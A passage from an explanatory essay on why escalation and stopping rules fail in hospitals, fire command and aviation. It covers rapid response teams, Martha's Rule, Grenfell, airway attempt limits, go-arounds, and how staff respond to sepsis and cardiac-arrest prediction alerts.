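The audit covers only women who bled severely, so it can't show how often the same lapses happen without harm. The local teams also chose the cases, and a much larger share of the women had bled heavily after an earlier birth than is usual for such patients. But a missing total is easy to fix if each team hands over the running total, the time of the last estimate and the name of the person now adding to it. The total will still often be too low, since people tend to underestimate heavy bleeding by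 eye. Weighing the soaked pads and cloths would help.

### Do rapid response teams save lives?

Many hospitals have tried to make the later links more reliable by creating rapid response teams, which any member of staff can call to a ward. The largest early test was MERIT, a trial that randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals either to introduce such a team or to carry on as before (Hillman et al., *The Lancet*, 2005).

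Hospitals with the new teams made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in hospitals without them. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was about the same, at 5.3 per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.9 without them.

One likely reason is that staff often didn't call the team. In the hospitals with teams, staff had called for only 30 percent of the patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care. MERIT is therefore weak evidence about what a team could achieve if staff called it whenever a patient met the criteria. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths also fell during the study in the two groups of hospitals combined, which made a difference between the groups harder to detect.

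Later results look better but are harder to trust. Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon pooled 29 studies in 2015 and found 13 percent fewer deaths and 35 percent fewer cardiac arrests among adults in hospitals with rapid response systems. Most of those studies compared a hospital before and after the change, so, as in the I-PASS study, something else may have caused the improvement. EPOCH, a randomized trial published in 2018, tested an early warning system for children in 21 hospitals and found no reduction in deaths. In a 2025 review, Ede and colleagues concluded that, despite many studies, there is little evidence that early warning systems strongly improve safety. Rapid response teams probably prevent some cardiac arrests, but the evidence that they reduce deaths is weak.

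### Martha's Rule

Most escalation rules lack a fallback for when the responsible staff do not act. Rapid response teams, for example, usually depend on ward staff to call them. Martha's Rule, which NHS England began introducing in 2024, in effect adds a fallback by giving patients and families a number to call when they think someone is getting worse and the treating team is not responding. Staff can call it too, and hospitals must ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse.

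Martha's Rule is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after a bicycle accident injured her pancreas. Her family had repeatedly told staff that she was getting worse. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

Hospitals had received 19,177 Martha’s Rule calls by the end of July 2026, including a record 1,678 that month, according to NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026). Of the total, 5,660 concerned acute deterioration, according to *Martha’s Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026) by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed breakdown, covering the first 13,481 calls.

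| Caller | Calls | Share about acute deterioration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |

Of the 4,336 calls about deterioration, 13 percent led to what NHS England classes as a transfer of care and 45 percent to another change in treatment. In the remaining 42 percent, the reviewing team gave advice but did not change the patient's care. Many of the calls that were not about deterioration also raised real problems, such as delayed drugs or tests.

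An earlier release, NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026), described the transfers as potentially life-saving. This is probably true of some, but the category is broad. Of the 574 transfers in the March data, 200 were explicitly to intensive care or high-dependency units, and another 203 were referrals to a specialist or specialist ward.

These figures can't show how many lives the rule has saved, because there is no comparison group. A patient who went to intensive care after a call might have gone there an hour later anyway, or the ward doctor might already have been on the way. The data also don't include similar patients whose families did not call, or the care that other patients missed while the reviewing team was busy.

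The same problem affects the report's figures on early warning scores. Of the deterioration calls with an earlier score on record, 81 percent had a score that would not have triggered an escalation, and 69 percent of these calls still led to a change in care. NHS England takes this as a sign that the rule finds patients whom the scores miss. That may well be true, but families are meant to call only when the treating team is not responding, which is more likely when the score is low. Patients with high scores often get help without a call and so don't appear in the data. The 81 percent therefore doesn't measure how often early warning scores miss deterioration. NHS England also urges caution and says it did not publish the data to compare escalation tools.

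A better test may still be possible because the first group of about 147 sites began reporting in September 2024, and the others did not join until August 2025 or later. Researchers could compare how unexpected deaths and cardiac arrests changed in the two groups during those 11 months, but the first hospitals had opted in, so they may already have been improving faster. The National Institute for Health and Care Research plans to fund a full national evaluation. So far it has published only an interim report on three hospitals, where patients, families and staff felt the rule gave them more of a voice.

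Families also have to know that they can call. *Patients', Relatives' and Healthcare Professionals' Experiences and Perceptions of Raising Concerns* (McKinney, Fitzsimons and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from 2019, before the rule existed, with patients and relatives at one hospital in Northern Ireland and one in the Republic of Ireland. Many were afraid of overstepping their role, and one relative had thought the nurse on duty was the only person she could ask. The notes of only one of the 12 patients recorded a concern that a relative had raised.

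A phone number and posters should help with this, but only 32 percent of people surveyed in September 2025 had heard of Martha's Rule, and people with more education were four times as likely to know about it. The interim evaluation also found barriers for people who are isolated, have cognitive impairments or face language difficulties. A confused patient without visitors is unlikely to phone, and still depends on a nurse to notice the change and call for help.

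## Why do teams carry on past the point where they should stop?

Calling for help does not end a failed plan, because the people who arrive may join in. Someone still has to decide to stop. At Grenfell Tower in London, fire commanders had only a vague threshold for abandoning the advice they were giving residents. Anesthesiologists have a numerical limit on attempts to insert a breathing tube, but they can lose count in an emergency. Airline pilots have exact criteria for abandoning a landing, but when those criteria are met, they continue the landing about 97 percent of the time.

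### "Stay put" at Grenfell Tower

Tall blocks of flats in Britain rely on fire-resistant walls and doors to keep a fire inside the flat where it starts. Other residents should then be safer at home than on a smoky staircase, so fire services tell them to stay put. On June 14, 2017, a fire that started in a fridge-freezer in Grenfell Tower spread to the building's exterior cladding. It reached the top about 35 minutes after the first emergency call, and 72 people died.

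The incident commander, the officer in charge at the scene, could revoke the "stay put" advice and order an evacuation. National guidance warned that the advice might become untenable if fire spread unexpectedly. But according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 1 Report* (2019), the guidance gave commanders very little practical help with evacuating a tower, beyond suggesting things like intercoms and loudhailers. Grenfell had no alarm or loudspeakers that could reach everyone, and the control room could only tell people to leave if they rang.

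| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 00:54 | A resident makes the first emergency call. |
| 01:30 | Flames have reached the top, and 112 of the 297 people in the tower have left. |
| 01:50 | Michael Dowden, the first incident commander, hands over. By now 168 people have left. |
| 01:56 | Andrew O'Loughlin, a much more senior officer, takes command. |
| 02:09 | A police helicopter crew reports residents leaning out of windows on the top six floors. |
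| 02:35 | The control room decides to tell all callers to leave. |
| 02:41 | O'Loughlin learns that 58 adults and 16 children are trapped. |
| 02:44 | Andrew Roe takes command and revokes the advice. |

The Inquiry found that Dowden should have started considering an evacuation by 01:30 and ordered one by 01:50. The control room changed its advice 45 minutes after that, and the incident commander changed his after 54 minutes. Barbara Lane, a fire engineer who gave expert evidence, thought the stay-put policy had effectively failed by 01:26, according to Inside Housing's *Stay put failed almost 90 minutes before Grenfell residents told to leave*.

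Nobody put the evidence together. Dowden could see the flames climbing and knew his crews were not stopping them, but he never asked the control room what callers were saying. He put another officer in charge of those calls without telling him how to report back. Control room staff could not see the fire, but they were hearing from people trapped on many floors. Firefighters coming back down the stairs knew how far the smoke had spread. The police declared a major incident at 01:26 without telling the fire brigade.

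Two senior officers away from the scene had no pictures of the fire and no reports from firefighters inside when they changed the control room's advice. The callers' accounts were enough to convince them that nowhere in the tower was safe. O'Loughlin could have asked for the same accounts. He thought the flats in the south-west corner were still a refuge, although seven calls had come from them before 02:00. He spent most of his time in a command vehicle, setting up a command structure.

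O'Loughlin even had his own threshold for changing course. He told the Inquiry that a fire needing 40 fire engines would mean evacuating the whole building. This fire reached that size at 02:03, seven minutes after he took command, but he continued with individual rescues. Around that time, at least one other officer said the advice should be revoked, but nobody discussed this with O'Loughlin.

The "stay put" policy was also hard to question. Apps, in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 54*, quotes a description of it as an "article of faith" that made departing from it unthinkable. Dowden was a relatively junior officer whose training had not prepared him for such a fire, and he would have had to overrule the policy on his own.

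The delay made evacuation harder. People could still get down the stairs at 01:50, when 129 were left in the building. By 02:44, black smoke filled the stairs, and Roe could no longer organize a mass evacuation. He sent in as many firefighters with long-duration breathing equipment as he could. After the control room changed its advice, 46 people escaped. Teams therefore have to set an abort threshold early enough for the next plan to work, which usually means some people will think it is too early.

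In *Grenfell Tower Inquiry phase 1 report published*, the firefighters' union (FBU) called the criticism of its members unfair. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 48* reports that the union later also questioned whether an evacuation was possible. The Inquiry conceded much of this, doubting that there were enough firefighters at 01:30 for a safe assisted evacuation and accepting that there was no established method for one. But 77 people had come down the stairs in the 15 minutes before 01:30, so the building could have emptied faster than it did. The union's objection seems to me a good defense of Dowden, but a weaker one of telling callers to stay for another 45 minutes without finding out what they were reporting.

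### What a successor inherits

The Inquiry found no specific decision by O'Loughlin to continue with "stay put". The strategy had evolved under Dowden and two other officers, and O'Loughlin did not discuss it with Dowden or the other officer who briefed him. He took it over as a given part of the situation, like the number of fire engines.

Handoffs add a problem that a single commander does not have. The person who chose a plan may know what would make them give it up, but often has not written it down or told anyone, so their successor gets the plan without that condition. The successor may also assume that a colleague had good reasons for the plan and be reluctant to change it within minutes of arriving.

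A new person may also start the waiting period again. Suppose the evening doctor treating the woman with the chest infection thinks she should move to another unit if the mask hasn't helped within an hour. The doctor goes home after 50 minutes and tells the night doctor only that she is on a mask. The night doctor reasonably decides to give the mask an hour. If the night doctor also hands over shortly before the hour is up, and the next doctor allows another hour, she could spend nearly three hours on a treatment that each doctor would have stopped after one.

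Roe's decision shows that a handoff can also end a bad plan. He revoked the advice as his first act, based on what he could see and without needing to consult the control room. He had less invested in the earlier decisions, but the decision was also more obvious by then because the fire had burned for another 48 minutes since O'Loughlin took over. O'Loughlin did not tell Roe that the command vehicle had heard nothing for 25 minutes from the officers managing the fire and the trapped callers.

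### The death of Elaine Bromiley

A general anesthetic can stop a patient from breathing, so the anesthesiologist has to get oxygen into the lungs, often by passing a tube into the windpipe (intubation). On March 29, 2005, Elaine Bromiley, 37, went into a clinic for routine sinus surgery. According to the *Independent Review on the Care Given to Mrs Elaine Bromiley* (Harmer, 2005), once she was unconscious, the team could not insert a mask into her throat, could hardly get any air into her lungs, and could not see her larynx to place a tube. Her oxygen saturation fell to 40 percent.

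After help arrived, two consultant anesthesiologists and a consultant surgeon were in the room, but they kept trying to intubate Bromiley. The alternative was to cut an opening into her windpipe through the front of the neck. A nurse fetched the instruments and announced that they were ready, but the doctors seemed not to notice. Bromiley suffered brain damage and died 13 days later without regaining consciousness. According to the review's summary, quoted in RCEMLearning's *Elaine Bromiley Case*, the doctors spent too much time trying to intubate her instead of getting oxygen into her by another route.

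Harmer's review shows that the nurses recognized the emergency but could not make themselves heard. A nurse who says it is time to cut into a patient's neck is contradicting three specialists on a question of judgment. But if the team has agreed to a maximum of three attempts, the nurse only has to say that the third one has failed.

### A limit on attempts

The current British guideline is *Difficult Airway Society 2025 guidelines for management of unanticipated difficult tracheal intubation*. The guideline (2025) sets out four plans in a fixed order:

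- Plan A is to intubate.
- Plan B is to ventilate through a device that sits above the larynx.
- Plan C is to ventilate through a face mask.
- Plan D is to open the airway through the front of the neck.

In a training drill based on its guideline, the Difficult Airway Society (2026) allows at most "3 + 1" attempts at intubation. In the guideline's 2015 edition, the extra attempt was for a more experienced colleague. In its scenario for novices, the society tells trainers that a participant may move on before using all three. After the last attempt, the doctor says aloud that intubation has failed and that the team is moving to Plan B. Someone gets the kit for Plan D ready while Plan B is still under way, which the society calls "priming". The next plan seems less drastic when the equipment is already on the trolley.

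The limit exists because failed attempts make later ones harder, which *When Our “Best” Isn’t Good Enough*, a 2025 case report, attributes to swelling and bleeding. The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *NAP4 Report and findings of the 4th National Audit Project* (2011) found that after repeated attempts the patient regularly deteriorated until the team could neither intubate nor ventilate. NAP4 collected serious complications, so it can't show how often a fourth or fifth attempt goes well. The Difficult Airway Society based its recommendations on expert consensus and a review of 1,241 papers. The case for some limit is strong, but nobody has shown that a limit of three is better than two or four.

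Teams also lose track of time. The *2022 American Society of Anesthesiologists* guidelines therefore advise doctors to track both time and the number of attempts. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation suggests giving this job to an observer who is not working on the airway.

*DAS Interprofessional Simulation Scenario* (Madden, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise built around a handoff during such a crisis. The participants hear an emergency buzzer and find a junior anesthesiologist on a third attempt, who is stressed and wants someone else to take over. The junior has tried a face mask but none of the devices for Plan B. The newcomers have to find out, without interrupting treatment, what the team has already tried. Otherwise they may restart at Plan A with what feels to them like a first attempt.

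The patient in the exercise gets worse slowly, with oxygen saturation drifting from 94 percent to 88, then to 70 and 60. Each reading is only a little lower than the one before, so there may be no moment that alarms everyone. If a participant wants several more attempts, the trainers can suggest that the team declare a failed intubation. Madden and colleagues ask participants afterwards how they dealt with the urge to have "one more go". That urge is an example of plan continuation bias, the tendency to stick to a plan after conditions have changed.

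### When should you stop? A worked example

An invented example shows how to choose a limit. Suppose the team can still get oxygen into the patient between attempts, and that the alternative to intubating is to wake the patient and postpone the operation. Successful intubation is worth 10 points more than waking the patient. Serious harm costs 100 points. The net gain from one more attempt is then

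(chance of success × 10) − (chance of serious harm × 100).

| Attempt | Chance of success | Chance of serious harm | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 0.5% | 7 − 0.5 = +6.5 |
| 2 | 45% | 1% | 4.5 − 1 = +3.5 |
| 3 | 25% | 2% | 2.5 − 2 = +0.5 |
| 4 | 10% | 5% | 1 − 5 = −4 |
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 0.5 − 10 = −9.5 |

The team should stop after the third attempt. The fourth attempt makes a loss, and no later attempt can make up for it because the gain keeps falling. I chose the numbers, so the answer's match with the society's limit is not evidence for that limit.

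The formula leaves out effort already spent because only the chances from now on matter. A doctor who has struggled for ten minutes may still feel that giving up would waste that time, and so try again. Optimism also leads to extra attempts. A doctor who thinks the fourth attempt has the same 70 percent chance as the first will calculate a gain of 2 points instead of a loss of 4.

A successor who doesn't know about the earlier attempts makes a bigger mistake, because they take the fourth attempt for the first and expect it to gain 6.5 points. The handoff therefore has to include the number of attempts so far as well as the limit.

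The right limit also depends on what the team would do instead of trying again. If they would have to cut into the patient's neck rather than wake the patient, a successful intubation might be worth 60 points because it avoids the cut. The fourth attempt would then gain 6 − 5 = 1 point, and the team should make it. But this calculation holds only while the patient is getting oxygen. Without oxygen, the chance of harm rises by the minute, and the 5 percent in the table is far too low.

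The main reason to set the limit beforehand is that nobody can do this arithmetic while a patient is turning blue. *Airway Management in the ICU and Emergency Department in Resource-Limited Settings*, a 2026 review, explains that airway plans come in steps partly to reduce delay and mental overload. A team that decides in advance can weigh the risks before anyone is committed to an approach, get the equipment ready, and make sure everyone in the room knows the limit.

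### Why pilots don't go around

Agreeing on a limit beforehand isn't enough to make teams stop. Pilots often land from bad approaches, even though most airlines require a stabilized approach. Exact values vary, but by 1,000 feet above the airport, or 500 feet in good visibility, the plane typically has to be on the correct path with its wheels and flaps set for landing. It must also be close to its target speed and descending no faster than about 1,000 feet per minute. If it doesn't meet these conditions, the crew should go around, which means climbing away and trying again.

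According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4 percent of approaches are unstable, and crews go around (abandon the landing) in only about 3 percent of those. Out of 10,000 approaches, about 400 would be unstable, and crews would continue with about 388 of them.

The rule does pick out riskier landings. The foundation's slides on the project show that 48 percent of runway excursions, in which a plane runs off the side or end of the runway, follow unstable approaches. If that figure and the 4 percent apply to similar flights, an unstable approach is about 22 times as likely as a stable one to end in an excursion:

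(48 ÷ 4) ÷ (52 ÷ 96) = 22

But excursions are so rare that pilots seldom see this themselves. A pilot who flies 200 approaches a year for 30 years would have about 240 unstable ones at the average rate, and would go around on seven. The other 233 would almost certainly end in ordinary landings, and each would make the rule look a little more cautious than it needs to be. A bad approach can also seem about to stabilize, since a plane that is too fast at 1,000 feet may have slowed enough by 600 feet.

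Pilots therefore differ from the doctors in the Bromiley case, who faced an emergency that most doctors never meet. Pilots have often exceeded the limit before without bad consequences.

### How firm should a limit be?

Enforcing the go-around rule would mean 388 extra go-arounds for every 10,000 approaches, nearly all of them in planes that would have landed safely. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* warns that go-arounds carry risks, which the industry needs to understand before it encourages more crews to go around. If a surgical team wakes a patient needlessly, the patient has to come back another day and have a second anesthetic.

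Estimates of the benefit of going around may be too high. Aviation Week's *Checklist* reports the foundation's finding that going around could have prevented 83 percent of runway excursions, or 54 percent of all accidents. The second figure seems to come from multiplying 83 percent by 65 percent, the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing, but not all of those accidents are excursions. The 83 percent also includes excursions by planes that were stable on the approach and became unstable only during the landing. Enforcing the approach criteria would not have prevented those excursions. To prevent them, crews would have had to keep judging the landing all the way to the runway.

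When nearly everyone breaks a rule, the rule may be wrong. In 2017, Curtis, a co-chair of the project, proposed changing "shall" to "should" in the international standard's list of what makes an approach stable. He also wanted airlines to track how often their crews comply and to set targets. I think this combination makes sense. If an airline believes that pilots can safely correct a small excess of speed at 1,000 feet, it should allow that in the criteria and insist on a go-around when an approach still fails them. When managers don't enforce a strict rule, new pilots also learn that the other limits may be negotiable.

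The objection that rules can't foresee everything is harder to answer. "Stay put" was a firm rule, and people died because commanders kept to it in a fire it wasn't written for. A rule requiring evacuation whenever flames reached the outside of a building could also kill people, by sending them out of safe flats into smoke. The Inquiry found that even at Grenfell, the choice after 02:00 was difficult for much of O'Loughlin's time in command.

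For events like this, a fixed time for reviewing the plan may work better than a fixed trigger. The commander could, for example, ask the control room every ten minutes what callers are reporting, then state what the current plan assumes and whether it is still true. At Grenfell, the assumption was that fire and smoke would stay out of most flats. This is only a suggestion, and reviews would take time from people who are already overloaded. But O'Loughlin would have had four reviews before 02:41, when the number of people trapped came as a complete surprise to him.

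The Difficult Airway Society's extra attempt is a good model for exceptions where a numerical limit exists. It allows only one more try, by a better-placed person who might succeed, and the team knows about it in advance. If a second expert arrives after that try has failed, the person handing over should say that the team has already used the extra attempt.

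## What goes wrong when an automated system hands over to people?

People who take over from an automated system usually have nobody to ask about what has happened so far, whereas a doctor who takes over during an airway crisis can ask the departing colleague how many attempts the team has made. Some systems hand over a case by sending an alert, as hospital software does when it flags a patient who may have sepsis. Staff may ignore the alert or trust it too much. Other systems have been doing the task themselves and give it back, as an autopilot does when it disconnects. The pilot can't ignore this, but may need more time to work out what is happening than the situation allows.

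### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software many US hospitals use for patient records, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened during 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays, yet missed 1,709 (67 percent) of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Only 12 percent of flagged patients went on to have sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, so staff would have had to examine eight patients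 to find one case. The model scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent, but it had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore score well by picking out patients whom staff already suspected of having sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, describes a reported success rate of 87 percent that fell to 63 percent on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 percent on data from before they ordered a blood culture.

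An alert about a patient whom the doctor is already treating gives the doctor no new information. The woman with the chest infection had her first antibiotic at 14:10, so a sepsis alert at 15:00 could be correct and still only interrupt her doctor. In the Michigan data, the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis (7 percent) whom staff had not treated promptly.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems. It ranked pairs of patients correctly 82 to 92 percent of the time and beat the first version at every site. But when the researchers set the threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff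 would have had to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. Most of this load arises because sepsis is rare, as with the false alarms from NEWS2.

The threshold that caught 60 percent of cases was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. The new model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. In Michigan, 30 percent of sepsis patients had already met the criteria by then, so the study had to leave them out. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 health care organizations still used the first.

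### Do newer alerts save lives?

Staff responded much better to TREWS, a sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians at five hospitals entered an evaluation for 89 percent of its 31,591 alerts, and for 53 percent within an hour. They confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of the alerts they evaluated. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The commentary gives much of the credit to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design TREWS from the start, but notes that the two systems also differ in their data, targets and hospital support.

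Adams and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2022) found about 19 percent fewer deaths among patients whose TREWS alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours than among patients whose alert was not confirmed in that time. The hospitals did not randomly assign patients to prompt or slow responses, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with TREWS. For example, a nurse with time to answer an alert quickly may also have time to give better care in other ways.

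The same problem is worse in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a 2026 trial on general wards. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of 2,906 flagged patients within 24 hours. About 15 of these patients had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with about 31 of the other 1,497. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone came, would fall into the group without a response, which could account for part of the gap.

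A system called CONCERN avoids this comparison by calculating risk from how often nurses check on a patient and what they record, rather than from vital signs alone. In a trial, researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use CONCERN or carry on as usual. NEJM Journal Watch reports that among about 60,000 admissions, 0.55 percent of patients died in units with the system and 0.95 percent in the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* adds that patients in the CONCERN units were about 25 percent more likely to go to intensive care and left the hospital more than half a day sooner.

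CONCERN may work because it passes on a worry the nurse already has. Nurses in the Perth study had trouble getting doctors to take their calls seriously, and a score visible to the whole team might have helped them. Still, a drop in deaths of more than 35 percent is very large for displaying a score, and another trial at other hospitals would make it easier to believe.

Hospitals also have to decide who gets the alert. At RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, the most serious alerts from another Epic model go directly to the rapid response team. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the committee in charge chose this over alerting the bedside nurse or the patient's main doctor. The share of high-risk patients' stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3 to 37.5 percent, and deaths among these patients fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers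 Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. These figures come from a before-and-after comparison at 11 hospitals that were also training their staff, and the researchers credit the whole program rather than the model.

Sending the alert straight to the team removes two steps where escalation often fails: the nurse deciding to call and the doctor deciding to come. But the nurse may know a harmless reason for the high score that the team hasn't heard when it arrives.

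*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* covers two randomized trials of sepsis alerts in emergency departments. In a Thai hospital, an alert cut the median time from triage to antibiotics from 50 minutes to 46. In the other trial, the system also notified a pharmacist, and the median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3 hours to 2.3. A department that takes three hours has more room to improve, so the larger reduction can't be attributed entirely to the pharmacist. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) describes a trial in Saudi Arabia in which even a simple rule-based alert reduced deaths on hospital wards.

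### When the alert is right and little changes

In Copenhagen, software analyzes emergency calls and estimates every second how likely it is that the patient's heart has stopped. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether this helps the dispatchers, most of whom are nurses. When the estimate passed a threshold, the researchers randomized whether the dispatcher saw an alert.

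Dispatchers who saw the alert recognized 296 of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests, or 93.1 percent. Without it, they recognized 304 of 336, or 90.5 percent. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are consistent with a recognition rate anywhere from about 2 percentage points lower to 7 higher with the alert. Dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes to recognize an arrest in both groups, although the software had flagged it about 20 seconds earlier.

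The trial was less likely to find a benefit than its designers expected. They planned its size around an improvement of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without the alert already recognized 90.5 percent of the arrests in the trial, which left only 9.5 points to gain. The trial included only calls that the software had flagged, and a trained nurse would recognize most of these too. Across all the calls the software processed, dispatchers recognized 77.5 percent of arrests and the software recognized 85 percent.

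Even so, dispatchers missed 22 arrests with the alert on their screens. They had reason to doubt the alerts, because 82 percent were false. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that if dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognized 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on full emergency responses. That is about 28 extra responses per extra arrest, but only a 2.7 percent increase in the total. Many ambulance services would probably accept that, although recognizing an arrest doesn't always save the patient.

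The instructions let dispatchers either ignore the alert or immediately send both an ambulance and a doctor. A smaller step, such as requiring the dispatcher to ask again whether the patient was breathing normally, might have suited an alert that is usually wrong. The trial did not test this.

### When staff follow a wrong prediction

Getting people to trust alerts more also has a drawback. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patient cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. Every case included vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, participants also saw an AI prediction that the patient would need emergency care, AI notes highlighting the relevant data, both, or neither.

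Accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60 percent, but performance fell by more than 100 percent when the prediction was most wrong. The researchers' AI Frontiers article, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), gives slightly different ranges of 53 to 67 percent better and 96 to 120 percent worse.

A fall of more than 100 percent is possible because performance here means how much more concern people showed for emergencies than for other cases. Suppose that without AI they gave emergencies an average concern of 7 and other patients 3, a gap of 4 points. A 50 percent improvement would widen the gap to 6, and a 100 percent fall would close it. A 120 percent fall would mean that people worried slightly more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

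An average can hide this. Take a gain of 60 percent when the AI is right and a loss of 108 percent when it is wrong, roughly the middle of the researchers' ranges. If the AI is wrong about one patient in ten, the average change is

(0.9 × 60) − (0.1 × 108) = 54 − 10.8 = +43 percent.

A hospital that looked only at this figure would consider the system a great success. The calculation treats every case as extreme, so a real average would be smaller, but it would still hide the failures.

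The misleading predictions did the most damage in cases that nurses handled easily without AI. AI Frontiers reports that participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, and that adding the notes made no significant difference. This casts doubt on a popular remedy, which is to have an alert identify the signals behind it. Suchi Saria, who led the work on TREWS and founded a company that sells it, argues for this in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. The notes in the experiment identified those signals and sometimes did not support the prediction, but participants followed it anyway. However, most participants were students looking at a screen, who could not walk over to the patient.

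Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's system flagged her for sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant that her kidneys were failing, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the order because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

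This is Hart's account. A hospital spokesperson declined to comment on the case, saying only that AI supports the judgment of its care teams and does not supersede it. Nobody can know what the fluid would have done, but the case shows how a prediction can turn into an order. The flag gave a probability of sepsis, the protocol required an action in response, and the charge nurse enforced it without a rule for exceptions. The firm treatment rule worked against the nurse who had examined the patient, whereas a firm escalation rule protects a nurse who wants help from a reluctant doctor.

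An alert can also be too vague to act on. At UC Davis Health in California, a sensor worn on the chest alerted nurses that vital signs had changed but gave no specifics. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, told Scientific American that colleagues usually noticed the sickest patients' problems first. The hospital dropped the sensor after about a year and said its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

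### The out-of-the-loop problem

Nurses who get an alert have usually been looking after patients all day, but a pilot whose autopilot disconnects may have done little flying for hours. Researchers call the loss of awareness and skill from such inactivity the out-of-the-loop problem.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why operators struggle to take over from automated systems. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including the rare failures. Failures are harder to handle than routine work, so the operator needs more skill than before but gets less practice, because the machine does the routine work. The operator also has to judge the state of the process without knowing how it has been behaving, which someone controlling it by hand would already know.

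Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this in 1995 with a simulated navigation task. When the automation failed, people who had relied on full automation decided more slowly than people who had done the task by hand. The full-automation group had taken in the facts about as well but understood them less well, so a display with more numbers would not necessarily help.

Lack of practice affects some skills more than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator at varying levels of automation. The pilots' ability to read the instruments and control the plane by hand had held up fairly well, even though many seldom practiced. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognizing an instrument failure, which are the skills a pilot needs most when the automation disengages.

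Air France Flight 447 is the best-known example. On June 1, 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. According to the 2012 final report by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), one of the two copilots at the controls pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The speed readings were valid again within about a minute, but the crew never recognized the stall. The plane hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

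The disconnection gave the copilots immediate responsibility but very little information about the state of the task. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the cockpit displayed no message about it. The copilots had to infer the disagreement, and they had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. The captain had also handed over to them eight minutes before the disconnection, when he left for a rest without giving clear operational instructions. He returned about a minute and a half into the emergency.

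The stall warning made things worse. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected it as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed became valid and the warning started again. A crew that had been flying by hand might have recovered anyway, but that is impossible to test. The investigators pointed to the equipment and training as well as the pilots' actions.

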